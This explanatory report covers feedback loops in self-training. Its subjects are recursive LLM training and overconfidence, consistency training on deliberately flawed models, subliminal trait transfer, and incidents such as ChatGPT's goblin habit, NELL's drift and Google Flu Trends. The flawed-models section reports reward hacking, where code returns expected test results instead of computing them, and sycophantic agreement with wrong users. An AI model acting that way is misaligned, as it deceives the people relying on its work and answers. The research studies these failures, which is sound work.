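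The theory assumes that the tagging program doesn't change which photographs people take, so it leaves out most of the loops in shops and police forces. It also describes how an existing link grows. The hospital example begins with more nurses than doctors, and self-training exaggerates that difference.

### Five rounds of recursive training

Sampling can also determine whether a language model becomes overconfident. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer 3,000 questions and then trained it on its own answers. They repeated this for five rounds and tested every version on the same 600 multiple-choice questions.

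In principle, training a model on its own answers need not make it more confident. Suppose a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. If it samples its training examples in those proportions, 70% of them will pull it towards A and 30% towards B. On average these pulls cancel out, because the proportions match what the model already predicts. Two common shortcuts upset this balance. The first is to drop the least likely words when generating text. Sumit and colleagues' standard set-up kept only the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability. The second is to train on each answer more than once. Their set-up used every answer twice, which pulls the model towards the answer it happened to sample.

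To see how much each shortcut mattered, they measured the entropy of the model's answers, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many words and low when it concentrates it on a few.

| Training set-up | Entropy kept from one round to the next | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, unlikely words dropped | 80% | 3 |
| Two passes, exact sampling | 86% | 1 |
| One pass, unlikely words dropped | 94% | 3 |
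| One pass, exact sampling | 100% | 1 |

A loss of 20% per round compounds to about 60% after four rounds. Dropping unlikely words also reinforces itself. In the first round, the most likely word had at least 95% of the probability at 73% of the steps, so the program always chose it at those steps. After five rounds, this was true of 90% of the steps.

Under the standard set-up, accuracy fell only slightly, from 57.3% to 56.7%. Sumit and colleagues had first adjusted the model's confidence to match its accuracy, but confidence ended 4.9 percentage points too high. Among the fifth of questions on which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%. The useful correlation between high confidence and a correct answer therefore weakened.

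The flat entropy in the last row of the table is what Taori and Hashimoto's condition would predict, since exact sampling keeps a model's outputs close to its learned distribution. However, this result comes from a single run, and the model's confidence on the multiple-choice questions ended 7.3 points too low even though the spread of its text stayed stable.

Some developers keep only the answers a model is most confident about, hoping to train on better data. Sumit and colleagues tested this kind of filtering separately. Confidence ended 4.6 points too high when they kept the more confident half of the answers, and 0.3 points too low when they kept a random half. This comparison also needs repeating, because the filtered version was run only once.

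All of these changes are relative to the model's starting point, and any further training can change a model, even training on good human text. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, used a matched control to separate the effect of training on a model's own output from the effect of further training in general. They trained two copies of the same language model for five generations, using the same number of steps and the same amount of text. In each generation, one copy trained on text that its previous version had written, and the other trained on fresh human text. They ran the experiment on Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma-2-2B.

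After five generations, perplexity on real text was 2.13 times as high for the self-trained Pythia as for its control, and 1.46 times as high for Gemma. Pythia's control also got worse, its perplexity rising from 23 to roughly 30 before levelling off, while Gemma's control improved. Without the control, all of the self-trained Pythia's roughly 2.8-fold increase over the original model would have seemed to come from synthetic text.

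Gupte and colleagues mainly studied what happened inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, each ideally representing something recognisable. An autoencoder fitted to the original model described the self-trained versions less and less well. In Gemma, this mismatch was small in an early layer and large in a late one. Adjusting the autoencoder to each new version removed most of the mismatch. But in Pythia, even after the adjustment, information that one or a few features had carried was spread over many. Gemma showed no consistent change of this kind.

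One of Gupte and colleagues' scores, "spurious correlation removal", tests how well researchers can use the features to remove a known shortcut from a classifier. It does not count false correlations created by recursive training. Neither this experiment nor Sumit and colleagues' tracked a link between two specific, unrelated features. Gupte and colleagues also trained each sequence of models only once and mixed no human text into the self-trained sequence, although real training data would usually contain some.

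### Flawed models that train on their own answers

To learn what self-training does to a particular false link, researchers have to plant one first. Two researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, did this on a large scale. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, built 108 deliberately flawed language models from seven existing ones. They planted four flaws, one per model:

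- **A spurious correlation.** The model rated restaurant reviews, and in its training data every review that mentioned "ambiance" was positive and every other review was negative.
- **Reward hacking.** The model learned to get a high score without doing the task, for example by writing code that returned the expected test results instead of calculating them.
- **Sycophancy.** The model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong.
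- **Emergent misalignment.** The model trained on risky financial advice and then gave harmful answers on other subjects too.

The sycophantic models also learned from an induced correlation. They were trained on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the correct answer and the model confirmed it, so the examples did not distinguish agreeing with the user from giving the right answer. When the researchers tested the models on problems where the user was wrong, the models agreed with the wrong answer 78% of the time on average.

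Africa and Mani then put each flawed model through one round of consistency training, meaning any method that rewards a model for agreeing with itself. They tried seven methods. In five, the model wrote answers to new prompts and then trained on those answers. Self-confidence generated three answers and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability. Diverse decoding generated answers in three ways and used a separate program to choose one. Multi-view consistency kept an answer only if the model gave the same one in another format. Self-refinement asked the model to improve its draft, and self-rewarding asked it to grade its answer and trained on the answer with the grade attached.

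The other two methods used pairs of prompts, one plain and one with wording that tended to bring out the flaw. Bias-augmented consistency training taught the model to answer the second prompt as it answered the first, and activation consistency training taught it to match its internal activity on the two prompts in the same way. As a control, the researchers used greedy self-training, in which the model trained on its most likely answers without any selection or checking.

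The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in how often the models showed each flaw. The averages cover the five smaller models, except those for greedy self-training, which cover four of the five.

| Method | Spurious correlation | Reward hacking | Sycophancy | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rate before the extra training* | *40%* | *76%* | *78%* | *18%* |
| Self-confidence | +2.2 | −2.8 | +4.2 | 0.0 |
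| Diverse decoding | −3.9 | −27.7 | −1.7 | +0.2 |
| Multi-view consistency | +2.5 | −2.0 | +4.2 | −1.4 |
| Self-refinement | +0.1 | −11.6 | +7.8 | −5.3 |
| Self-rewarding | −2.7 | −1.5 | +6.0 | −1.9 |
| Bias-augmented | −13.2 | −48.5 | +10.0 | −17.5 |
| Activation consistency | +9.5 | −55.2 | +18.8 | −17.2 |
| Greedy self-training (control) | +1.2 | −7.1 | −0.7 | −0.8 |

Reward hacking fell on average under every method, and sycophancy rose under all but diverse decoding and the control. The very large falls in reward hacking call for some caution, because a model that has lost much of its ability may also be worse at cheating. After the last two consistency methods, the models scored only 26% and 28% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge where guessing gives 25%, compared with an average of about 52% after the other five methods.

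Consistency training left the "ambiance" link about as strong as before. Africa and Mani tested the link on 4,279 reviews that contradicted the planted pattern. Before consistency training, the models followed the pattern in 40% of them. Over 173 runs, this share fell about as often as it rose, and no method that trained on the model's own answers changed it by as much as 4 percentage points on average. A plausible reason is that the models were labelling more reviews with the rule they had already learned, so the new labels added no information. The labels may still have lost some of their scatter, as in the retraining example, but this test did not measure that.

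Individual runs typically differed from these averages by 8 to 12 points in either direction. The results also changed with model size. In ten runs on models with 70 billion parameters, the "ambiance" share fell by an average of 25.5 points. Reward hacking, which had fallen in the smaller models, rose in all ten runs, by an average of 23 points. But for each flaw, those ten runs started from only two flawed models, so they provide much weaker evidence than ten independent tests would.

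The change in sycophancy depended on the model's earlier training. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed in the version already trained with human feedback to follow instructions. Most people use instruction-trained models, but developers often apply their own training to base models.

### When selection amplifies a flaw

Africa and Mani also proved when choosing among a model's own answers makes a flaw more common. Suppose the model writes k answers to a prompt independently of one another, a program gives each a score s, and the model trains on the highest-scoring one. Let

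η(s) = the probability that an answer with score s is flawed

If η(s) never falls as s rises, the chosen answer is at least as likely to be flawed as an ordinary one, and increasing k never lowers that probability. If η(s) never rises as s rises, the reverse holds.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers get a high score and half a low one. Of the high-scoring answers 50% are flawed, and of the low-scoring ones 30%, so the overall rate is 40%. With three answers to choose from, at least one has a high score 7 times out of 8, and the chosen answer is flawed with probability

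7/8 × 50% + 1/8 × 30% = 47.5%

With ten answers, the figure is almost exactly 50%. It can't go higher in a single round, because 50% is the rate among the high-scoring answers. If high-scoring and low-scoring answers had flaws at the same rate, choosing between them wouldn't change the figure, however many answers the model wrote.

The proof is sound, but it explains little of what happened in the experiments. In most of the cases Africa and Mani checked, the rate of flaws varied by less than 10 points between the lowest and highest scores. Generating more answers didn't have the predicted steady effect either. Self-rewarding reduced reward hacking most when there was only one answer, and did not reduce it at all with eight.

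Greedy self-training, the control, involves no selection, but reward hacking still fell in 70% of runs. Africa and Mani conclude that training on self-written text is the main cause of the fall, because the text differs from what the flawed model would normally produce. They suspect that reward hacking is fragile because it consists of many different tricks, whereas agreeing with the user is one simple habit that persists when the wording or format changes. In support, they found that models of two sizes differed about ten times as much in their answers on the reward-hacking prompts as on the sycophancy prompts.

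Selection may matter more for sycophancy, which rose under four of the five answer-writing methods but not under the control. This is less certain than it appears in the table, because only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy by a statistically significant amount in direct comparisons with greedy self-training. Most of the methods also generated answers more randomly than the control did, which could account for some of the difference. A separate test provides better support. In it, an outside program trained to judge answer quality chose the answers, and sycophancy rose in 18 of 20 runs, though only by 1.5 points on average.

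The experiment covers a single round of self-training on flaws the researchers had planted, so it can't show whether a small change would grow, fade or level off over further rounds. It does show that a model's agreement with itself is poor evidence that a learned link is true. The "ambiance" rule passed checks for this agreement about as well after training as before.

### A preference for owls in lists of numbers

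Africa and Mani had planned to include a fifth trait but could not produce it reliably. It came from work on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and co-authors first described the effect in 2025, in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every output that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

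The teacher's internal state is a confounder because it influences both the teacher's preference for owls and, very slightly, its choice of numbers. The effect depends on the student having started from the same model as the teacher, or a very similar one. Students built on a different model generally did not pick up the preference, so the numbers do not contain information about owls that any model could learn. Cloud and co-authors proved for a simple case that if the student and teacher start with identical parameters, a small enough training step towards the teacher's numbers cannot move the student away from the teacher's other behaviour, and will usually move it closer.

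Schrodi and co-authors later reproduced the effect in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) but found it fragile. They traced it to a few places in the lists where a teacher with a different preference would have written something else. Leaving those places out of the training removed most of the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

Africa and Mani also had trouble reproducing the effect. Fewer than a fifth of their 25 runs on five models raised the preference by more than 5 points, and there was no clear pattern in which models failed. They used 50 training examples, far fewer than the thousands of number lists in the original work, so their results show that the effect is hard to produce reliably but do not refute the original result.

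Self-training meets the main condition for subliminal learning, since the teacher is an earlier version of the student. So a developer who removed every mention of a trait from a model's output could still pass some of it on to the next version. However, Cloud and co-authors tested only one round of this transfer, and a trait could fade or build up over repeated rounds.

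## Incident reports: goblins, cookies and influenza

Africa and Mani knew what was wrong with their language models because they had planted the flaws. When a system in ordinary use behaves oddly, its engineers have to work backwards from the behaviour to a cause, usually without an unaffected copy for comparison. Engineers did this for a chatbot that kept mentioning goblins, a web-reading program that classed computer files as baked goods, and a flu monitor whose estimates were too high for two years. A feedback loop explains only part of each case.

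### A reward that favoured goblins

OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, one of which was "Nerdy". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026) traces ChatGPT's increasingly frequent mentions of goblins and similar creatures to the training for that personality. The training used reinforcement learning, in which a reward signal scores a model's answers and the model becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. OpenAI designed this reward to encourage a playful, nerdy style.

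The first signs came after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. Users complained that the model was oddly familiar with them, so OpenAI checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for the check to include both. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can increase that much and still be rare, and OpenAI did not find the level alarming.

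GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase a few months later. This time OpenAI found that Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response. The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains some of this difference. But goblins also seemed to become more common with each new model, so OpenAI suspected the training.

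Its researchers took answers the model had written during training and compared those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with others to the same problem. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with those words higher. With no bias either way, the figure would be about 50%.

This comparison doesn't prove that the creatures themselves raised the score. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness, so playfulness may explain both the goblins and the high scores. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing each goblin with a different metaphor and scoring the answer again. Either way, the effect on the model would have been much the same, because reinforcement learning tends to strengthen whatever high-scoring answers have in common, including accidental features.

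### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other responses. OpenAI therefore tracked the creature words during training, both with and without the instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Mentions could still be concentrated in Nerdy responses, because equal proportional growth preserves the ratio between the rates. If one rate starts at 78 and the other at 1, and both double, they end at 156 and 2.

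OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour. One way this can happen is through ordinary generalisation. The same network writes responses under every set of instructions, so a training step that makes mentions of goblins more likely under one set will often make them more likely under others.

The habit can also spread through a feedback loop between training stages or model versions. OpenAI reports that some of the playful answers that received a high reward contained a creature word, and that the word then appeared in more of the model's outputs. Developers reused some of those outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and this made the word even more likely. Reinforcement learning is itself a feedback loop, because the model learns from answers it has just written, so it is unclear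 how much of the increase came from reusing outputs as examples.

The best evidence for generalisation is that both rates rose together during training. However, they would also have risen together if something other than the Nerdy reward, such as a different reward, had made creature words more common everywhere. Retraining without the Nerdy reward would have distinguished these explanations, but OpenAI reports no such run.

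The evidence for reuse comes from GPT-5.5. When OpenAI searched that model's fine-tuning data, it found "many" examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI does not say how many examples it found or what share of them a model had written. GPT-5.5 also mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, although OpenAI never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5.

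The loop appears to explain that increase, but the faulty reward may also have acted on GPT-5.5 directly, because the model began training before OpenAI had found the cause of the goblins. In Africa and Mani's experiment, one round of training on a model's own answers left a planted link about as strong as before, so reuse may have preserved the goblins more than it multiplied them. The published figures make generalisation likely and reuse plausible, but they don't show how much each contributed to the increase.

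OpenAI's later actions don't settle the question either. It retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblins and gremlins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. But if two thirds of the goblins were in Nerdy responses, removing that option would cut the total by about two thirds even if the model didn't change. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, so a decline in later models won't show which of those two changes mattered more.

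In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction. It suppresses the words but doesn't change what the model has learned, and OpenAI published a command that lets users remove the instruction and bring the goblins back.

OpenAI investigated its own chatbot. Outsiders can count goblins in the chatbot's answers, but they can't examine the evidence for any of the causal steps, which consists of reward scores, fine-tuning data and goblin rates during training. OpenAI has little reason to invent such an embarrassing mistake, but it chose which comparisons to run and which figures to publish.

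### Internet cookies as baked goods

The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, was a program at Carnegie Mellon University that began reading the web around the clock in January 2010. Its builders gave it 500 million web pages and hundreds of categories, such as sports and cities, with about a dozen examples of each.

*Never-Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) describes how NELL learned in rounds of two steps. First, several modules proposed new facts. One looked at the words around a phrase, another at its spelling, and another at the layout of web pages. The program then updated its store of "beliefs", the paper's term for statements with a confidence attached. In the second step, each module trained again on the updated store. NELL therefore used self-training, with occasional corrections from people.

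Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, an article from the program's first year, reports that it labelled "internet cookies" as baked goods and that this set off "a domino effect of mistakes". Engadget's *NELL machine learning system could easily beat you at Trivial Pursuit* (2010) quotes the *New York Times* on the "avalanche" that followed. Press accounts give the steps:

1. The program correctly learned that cookies are baked goods.
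2. It put "Internet cookies" in the same category.
3. It had read the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", so the words "I deleted my" now appeared next to a supposed baked good.
4. It read "I deleted my files" and classed computer files as baked goods as well.

The university's article confirms the first mistake and the errors that followed, but the detail about computer files comes only from the press accounts. That detail fits the program's design, since one module classified phrases by the words around them.

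The first mistake didn't need a feedback loop. In a blog post for Oxford University Press (2010), the linguist Dennis Baron attributed it to the program having learned that cookies are baked goods. Any program that generalises from one phrase to a similar one could make this mistake in a single round. The mistake about files did need the loop, because the false label had to enter the training examples before "I deleted my" could count as evidence of baking. The link between those words and baked goods is an induced correlation, since people who used them on the web were writing about deleting files.

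Researchers call this kind of gradual change semantic drift. For example, a list of women's first names can drift into a list of flowers once a program has added Iris and Rose. Gupta, Roth and Schütze (2018) describe in *Joint Bootstrapping Machines for High Confidence Relation Extraction* how a single false entry contaminates every later round. They reduced the problem by starting with both known pairs of names and known phrasings, and using each to restrict what the program accepted for the other. On four kinds of relationship, their method scored 0.87 on a combined measure of accuracy and completeness, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method.

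Another restraint is to learn several categories at once and forbid overlaps between them. Murphy and Curran tested the strengths and limits of this approach in *Experiments in Mutual Exclusion Bootstrapping*. NELL's builders used it too, declaring, for instance, that a beverage cannot be a city. But the restraint works only if someone has supplied the right competing category. Mitchell and colleagues found that many of NELL's false "machine learning authors" were computer scientists from other fields, and expected adding those fields as categories to help.

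They also describe an error like the one with the cookies. NELL had correctly learned sports positions such as "quarterback", but it also came to classify phrases ending in "layer", including "cloud layer", as sports positions with high confidence. The published account doesn't explain how this started, though "player" ends in the same five letters. Mitchell and colleagues attribute the spread of such errors to self-training.

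### What the corrections did

In *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) estimated that 74% of NELL's 242,000 beliefs were correct after 67 days, which implies that about 63,000 were wrong. The program's estimated accuracy fell from 90% after the first month to 71% two months later, so the share of errors nearly tripled.

The team then began spending a few minutes every two weeks finding and correcting errors. By October 2010, NELL had nearly 440,000 beliefs, and Evans gave its accuracy as 87% in *A computer learns the hard way*. The corrections may have caused this recovery by interrupting the drift, but the team was also developing the program further, and there was no uncorrected copy of NELL for comparison.

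Over the first 802 rounds, people gave the program 85,088 corrections, nearly all of which marked a belief as wrong. That is only 2.4 per month for each category or relation. Most came from project members in the first two years, and from website visitors and Twitter followers later. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of such fact collections, also describes these interventions as NELL's protection against semantic drift.

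Mitchell and colleagues tested 12 versions of NELL dating from between 2010 and 2016. They checked about 11,000 of its statements by hand, leaving out any that people had already corrected. Accuracy improved over the years even as the number of corrections fell, so the loop seems to have done more good than harm, at least with human help. But accuracy varied widely by category. Among the 1,000 statements with NELL's highest confidence scores, more than 95% were right for rivers and body parts, but well under half were right for capital cities.

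The program could not find all of these errors by checking its beliefs against one another. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a program learning on its own can detect whether it is consistent, but not whether it is correct. If its modules make mistakes independently, however, an engineer can calculate their accuracy from how often they agree. Suppose three modules each answer yes/no questions correctly 90% of the time. Any two are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. An engineer who knows only that each pair agrees 82% of the time, and that the modules do better than chance, can reverse this arithmetic to find that each is 90% accurate.

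Now suppose all three modules have picked up the same false rule from the shared store, and it makes them wrong on a tenth of the questions. They always agree on those questions, so their overall agreement rises to 84%. The engineer's calculation now gives an accuracy of 91%, although the true figure has fallen to 81%. A loop that trains every module on the same beliefs can create this kind of shared error.

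Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that NELL's modules did not make fully independent mistakes, so they adjusted the calculation. In a test on 15 categories, the adjusted estimates differed from the true accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. Getting this result required people to establish the true accuracy first.

### A flu monitor that also detected winter

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate how many US doctor visits were for flu-like illness. Its estimates appeared one to two weeks before the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which come from doctors' reports. According to *Social media*, a review of tools for tracking outbreaks, Google built it by comparing 50 million common searches with past CDC figures and combining the 45 that matched best. Early reports put its accuracy at 97%.

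*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) argued that this method was almost bound to select searches that had nothing to do with flu, because Google was matching 50 million search terms against only 1,152 data points. Google's developers had noticed that searches about high school basketball closely followed the flu figures, and had removed such terms by hand. The confounder is winter, when both the basketball season and the flu season occur.

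The problem comes from seasonal patterns as well as the number of candidates. Weekly flu figures rise and fall slowly with the seasons, like the series that Yule studied, so a search term that peaks every January will match them well for years. If the 1,152 data points were independent, the best of 50 million entirely random series would have a correlation of only about 0.16 with the flu figures. Removing the obviously irrelevant terms still leaves those that sound medical but mainly follow the cold weather.

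The 2009 H1N1 flu pandemic exposed this weakness when Flu Trends missed its first wave, which came outside the usual flu season. Lazer and colleagues called the original system "part flu detector, part winter detector". This was ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns patterns that do not hold beyond its original data. The estimates had not influenced the data, and a system trained only once would have failed in the same way.

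Google updated the model in September 2009 using data from the start of the pandemic. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, the new version did better on the second wave but overestimated the 2012–13 season and put its peak three weeks late. Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The estimates were more than 50% too high for the 2011–12 season, and in early 2013 they reached more than twice the CDC's figure.

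A simple projection from older CDC reports and the time of year would have had an average error 36% smaller than that of Flu Trends. Combining the two would have cut Flu Trends' error by more than half, so the searches did contain useful information. One week's error also helped to predict the next, so regular adjustment to the latest CDC figures could have removed much of the overestimate.

### Changes in the search service

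Lazer and colleagues thought changes to Google's search service were a likely cause of the overestimates. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, so someone who looked up the flu might next look up flu treatments. In February 2012, it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses. Either change could produce more flu-related searches from the same number of sick people.

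The evidence for this is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked Flu Trends' errors. But Google never published the 45 searches it used, so Lazer and colleagues had to look for similar ones with a public Google tool that gave only national data. The timing fits the first change better than the second, because the run of high estimates began in August 2011. Google also changed its search service constantly, with 86 changes reported for June and July 2012 alone, so it is hard to attribute the errors to any one change.

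The feedback loop in this account was in Google's search service. Google based its suggestions largely on what other people had searched for, so it suggested popular searches more often, which made them more popular still. Flu Trends' estimates did not influence the suggestions, but the suggestions changed the searches that Flu Trends used as data, and it kept using a formula from before the change.

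Flu Trends would have been part of a feedback loop if its estimates had caused more searches, for example by prompting alarming news stories that led healthy people to search for flu. The *Social media* review names news coverage as one reason for the overestimates. Lazer and colleagues accept that it may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but they argue that a single media panic can't explain more than two years of high estimates. News coverage could have raised the estimates even if Flu Trends hadn't caused the coverage.

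More frequent retraining would have helped Flu Trends, though it would have been risky in the goblin case. The CDC's figures came from doctors, and Flu Trends had little influence on them, so each update could have corrected the model using data from outside the feedback loop. Instead, Google left the 2009 model almost unchanged until October 2013 and stopped publishing estimates in 2015.

### How incidents reach publication

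An incident report can show that a mechanism operates in a real system, which a simulation cannot. NELL's mistake about computer files is good evidence that self-training can turn one false label into a false rule without anyone arranging it. A handful of such reports is very weak evidence of how often this happens, because nobody publishes a count of the systems that ran for years without trouble or had trouble that nobody noticed.

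Each of these three faults was unusually easy to notice. Goblins stand out in an answer about software. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that people found the instruction about creatures in Codex after the release of GPT-5.5, and that OpenAI explained itself once enough people were talking about it. NELL's team published the program's beliefs on the web, where anyone could see the mistakes.

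Researchers could check Flu Trends against an official figure every week. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) evaluated the system against this figure on behalf of Google and the CDC. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) did so independently for 2003 to 2013. If a loop made a lender's model slightly underestimate how much some applicants would repay, it would produce no funny word, and no outside agency would report each week what those applicants would have repaid.

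The incidents themselves are also recorded selectively. Suppose 100 systems each contain a harmful or embarrassing loop, and only 10 of the loops are conspicuous. If half of the conspicuous loops are reported in publications but only one in a hundred of the others are, readers will see about five conspicuous cases and one inconspicuous one. They might conclude that most such loops are conspicuous, when only one in ten is.

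Companies may also be more willing to publish harmless faults than damaging ones. If so, the published cases will make the consequences of feedback loops look milder than they are. A famous failure can have the opposite effect and make a whole field look worse than it is. In *Twitter* (2014), a short reply to other researchers who used online data to track disease, Lazer and colleagues stressed that Flu Trends' problems were not inherent to such work.

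## Field data: decisions that rest on induced correlations

A hospital, police force or company that relies on an induced correlation can do much more damage than a chatbot that mentions goblins too often. It can do so in three main ways: by acting on a link that isn't causal, by treating people differently based on an accidental proxy for a trait such as race or pregnancy, or by mistaking a machine learning system's own effects for proof that the system is accurate. Data from real patients, residents and customers illustrate these risks, though they rarely show that a feedback loop caused the harm.

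### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is cheaper and safer. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one program in the project learned the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

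The records did contain this pattern. Doctors considered these patients to be in great danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care. According to Caruana and colleagues, the treatment worked so well that the patients' death rate fell below the average. This link came from doctors' decisions rather than a machine-learning feedback loop, but it would have become part of one if a hospital had let a model trained on those records decide whom to admit.

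Suppose that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die if they go to intensive care and 20% die if they stay at home. A hospital adopts a predictive model, sends home everyone whose predicted risk of death is below 10%, and retrains the model each year on the previous year's patients.

| Year | Risk the model has learned for asthma patients | Where the hospital treats them | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
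| Before the model | – | Intensive care | 50 |
| 1 | 5% | At home | 200 |
| 2 | 20% | Intensive care | 50 |
| 3 | 5% | At home | 200 |

Retraining after the first year corrects the mistake, but retraining after the second brings it back. If the hospital trained on all past years together, the estimated risk would eventually hover around 10%, and the hospital would send these patients home in about one year out of three. The figures are invented, and real doctors would probably overrule such a model. But the model would be wrong in the same way each time, because the hospital would be using the result of a decision as a reason to change that decision.

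A test on held-back patients would not have revealed the danger, because the same doctors had treated those patients the same way. In one of the project's data sets, neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided against using the networks on patients because, although they knew how to correct the asthma rule, they couldn't see what else the networks had learned.

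Caruana and colleagues later returned to 14,199 of the project's patients, 11% of whom had died. They used a model that lets a doctor see how each of 46 features changes the predicted risk. The model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression and reproduced the asthma link. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. In a 2017 conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana added heart disease to the list.

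Patients had a lower predicted risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney damage, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. The title of *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) describes this problem well. A hospital that stopped ordering the test would lower its patients' predicted risk without making any of them healthier.

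Caruana and colleagues state the intensive-care explanation but do not test it. In his slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If early arrival explained the whole link, these patients would be less ill when they reached the hospital, and sending some of them home would be less dangerous. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need similar patients who had received different care, and withholding intensive care to get such data would be unethical.

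This also makes the model hard to repair. An engineer can delete the asthma feature, but the model then treats asthma patients like everyone else, which still underestimates their risk without treatment. The model can also recover part of the link from related features, such as wheezing. Caruana and colleagues also suggest having an expert redraw the curve so that asthma raises the predicted risk, but the expert then has to choose a value that the data do not contain.

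### Models that stay accurate while patients die

In the asthma example, the extra deaths would show up as prediction errors, because the model predicted 5% and 20% died. But some harmful models continue to score well. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of the treatment's side effects. The hospital trains a model to predict six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumour, then reserves radiotherapy for patients with a good prognosis, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients who benefit most.

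The following invented figures show the effect for 1,000 patients of each kind. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, with ties counted as half.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Deaths within six months | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

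Another 200 patients die, and the model appears to have improved. It had predicted worse survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and its use widened the survival gap between them and other patients, so the outcomes fit its predictions better.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when this happens in a simple setting, where the model uses one yes/no feature to split patients into two groups and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment helps both groups, or at least harms neither, and the hospital now gives it only to the group with the better prognosis, the AUC cannot fall. Some patients have lost a useful treatment if the hospital used to treat everyone, but some have gained one if it used to treat no one. Because the AUC can rise in either case, it can't be used to tell whether patients were harmed unless the old policy is known.

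A model's AUC can also fall because treatment is working. Suppose 1,000 high-risk patients have a 40% chance of a heart attack and 1,000 low-risk patients have a 10% chance. Doctors then start treating the high-risk group and reduce its rate to 15%, which prevents 250 heart attacks. The two groups' rates are now much closer, so the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56, and a hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw it.

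Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted risks with observed rates, helps more. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model in their setting can be calibrated both before and after its introduction only if it changes no treatment that affects outcomes. A model that does change outcomes should therefore lose its calibration, whether it helps or harms patients.

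Engineers usually respond to lost calibration by retraining, which can hide the harm. The retrained radiotherapy model would correctly predict 20% survival, and the hospital would go on withholding the treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant. Such patients no longer receive ECMO and die, so the retrained model predicts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the hospital will have no data to show it.

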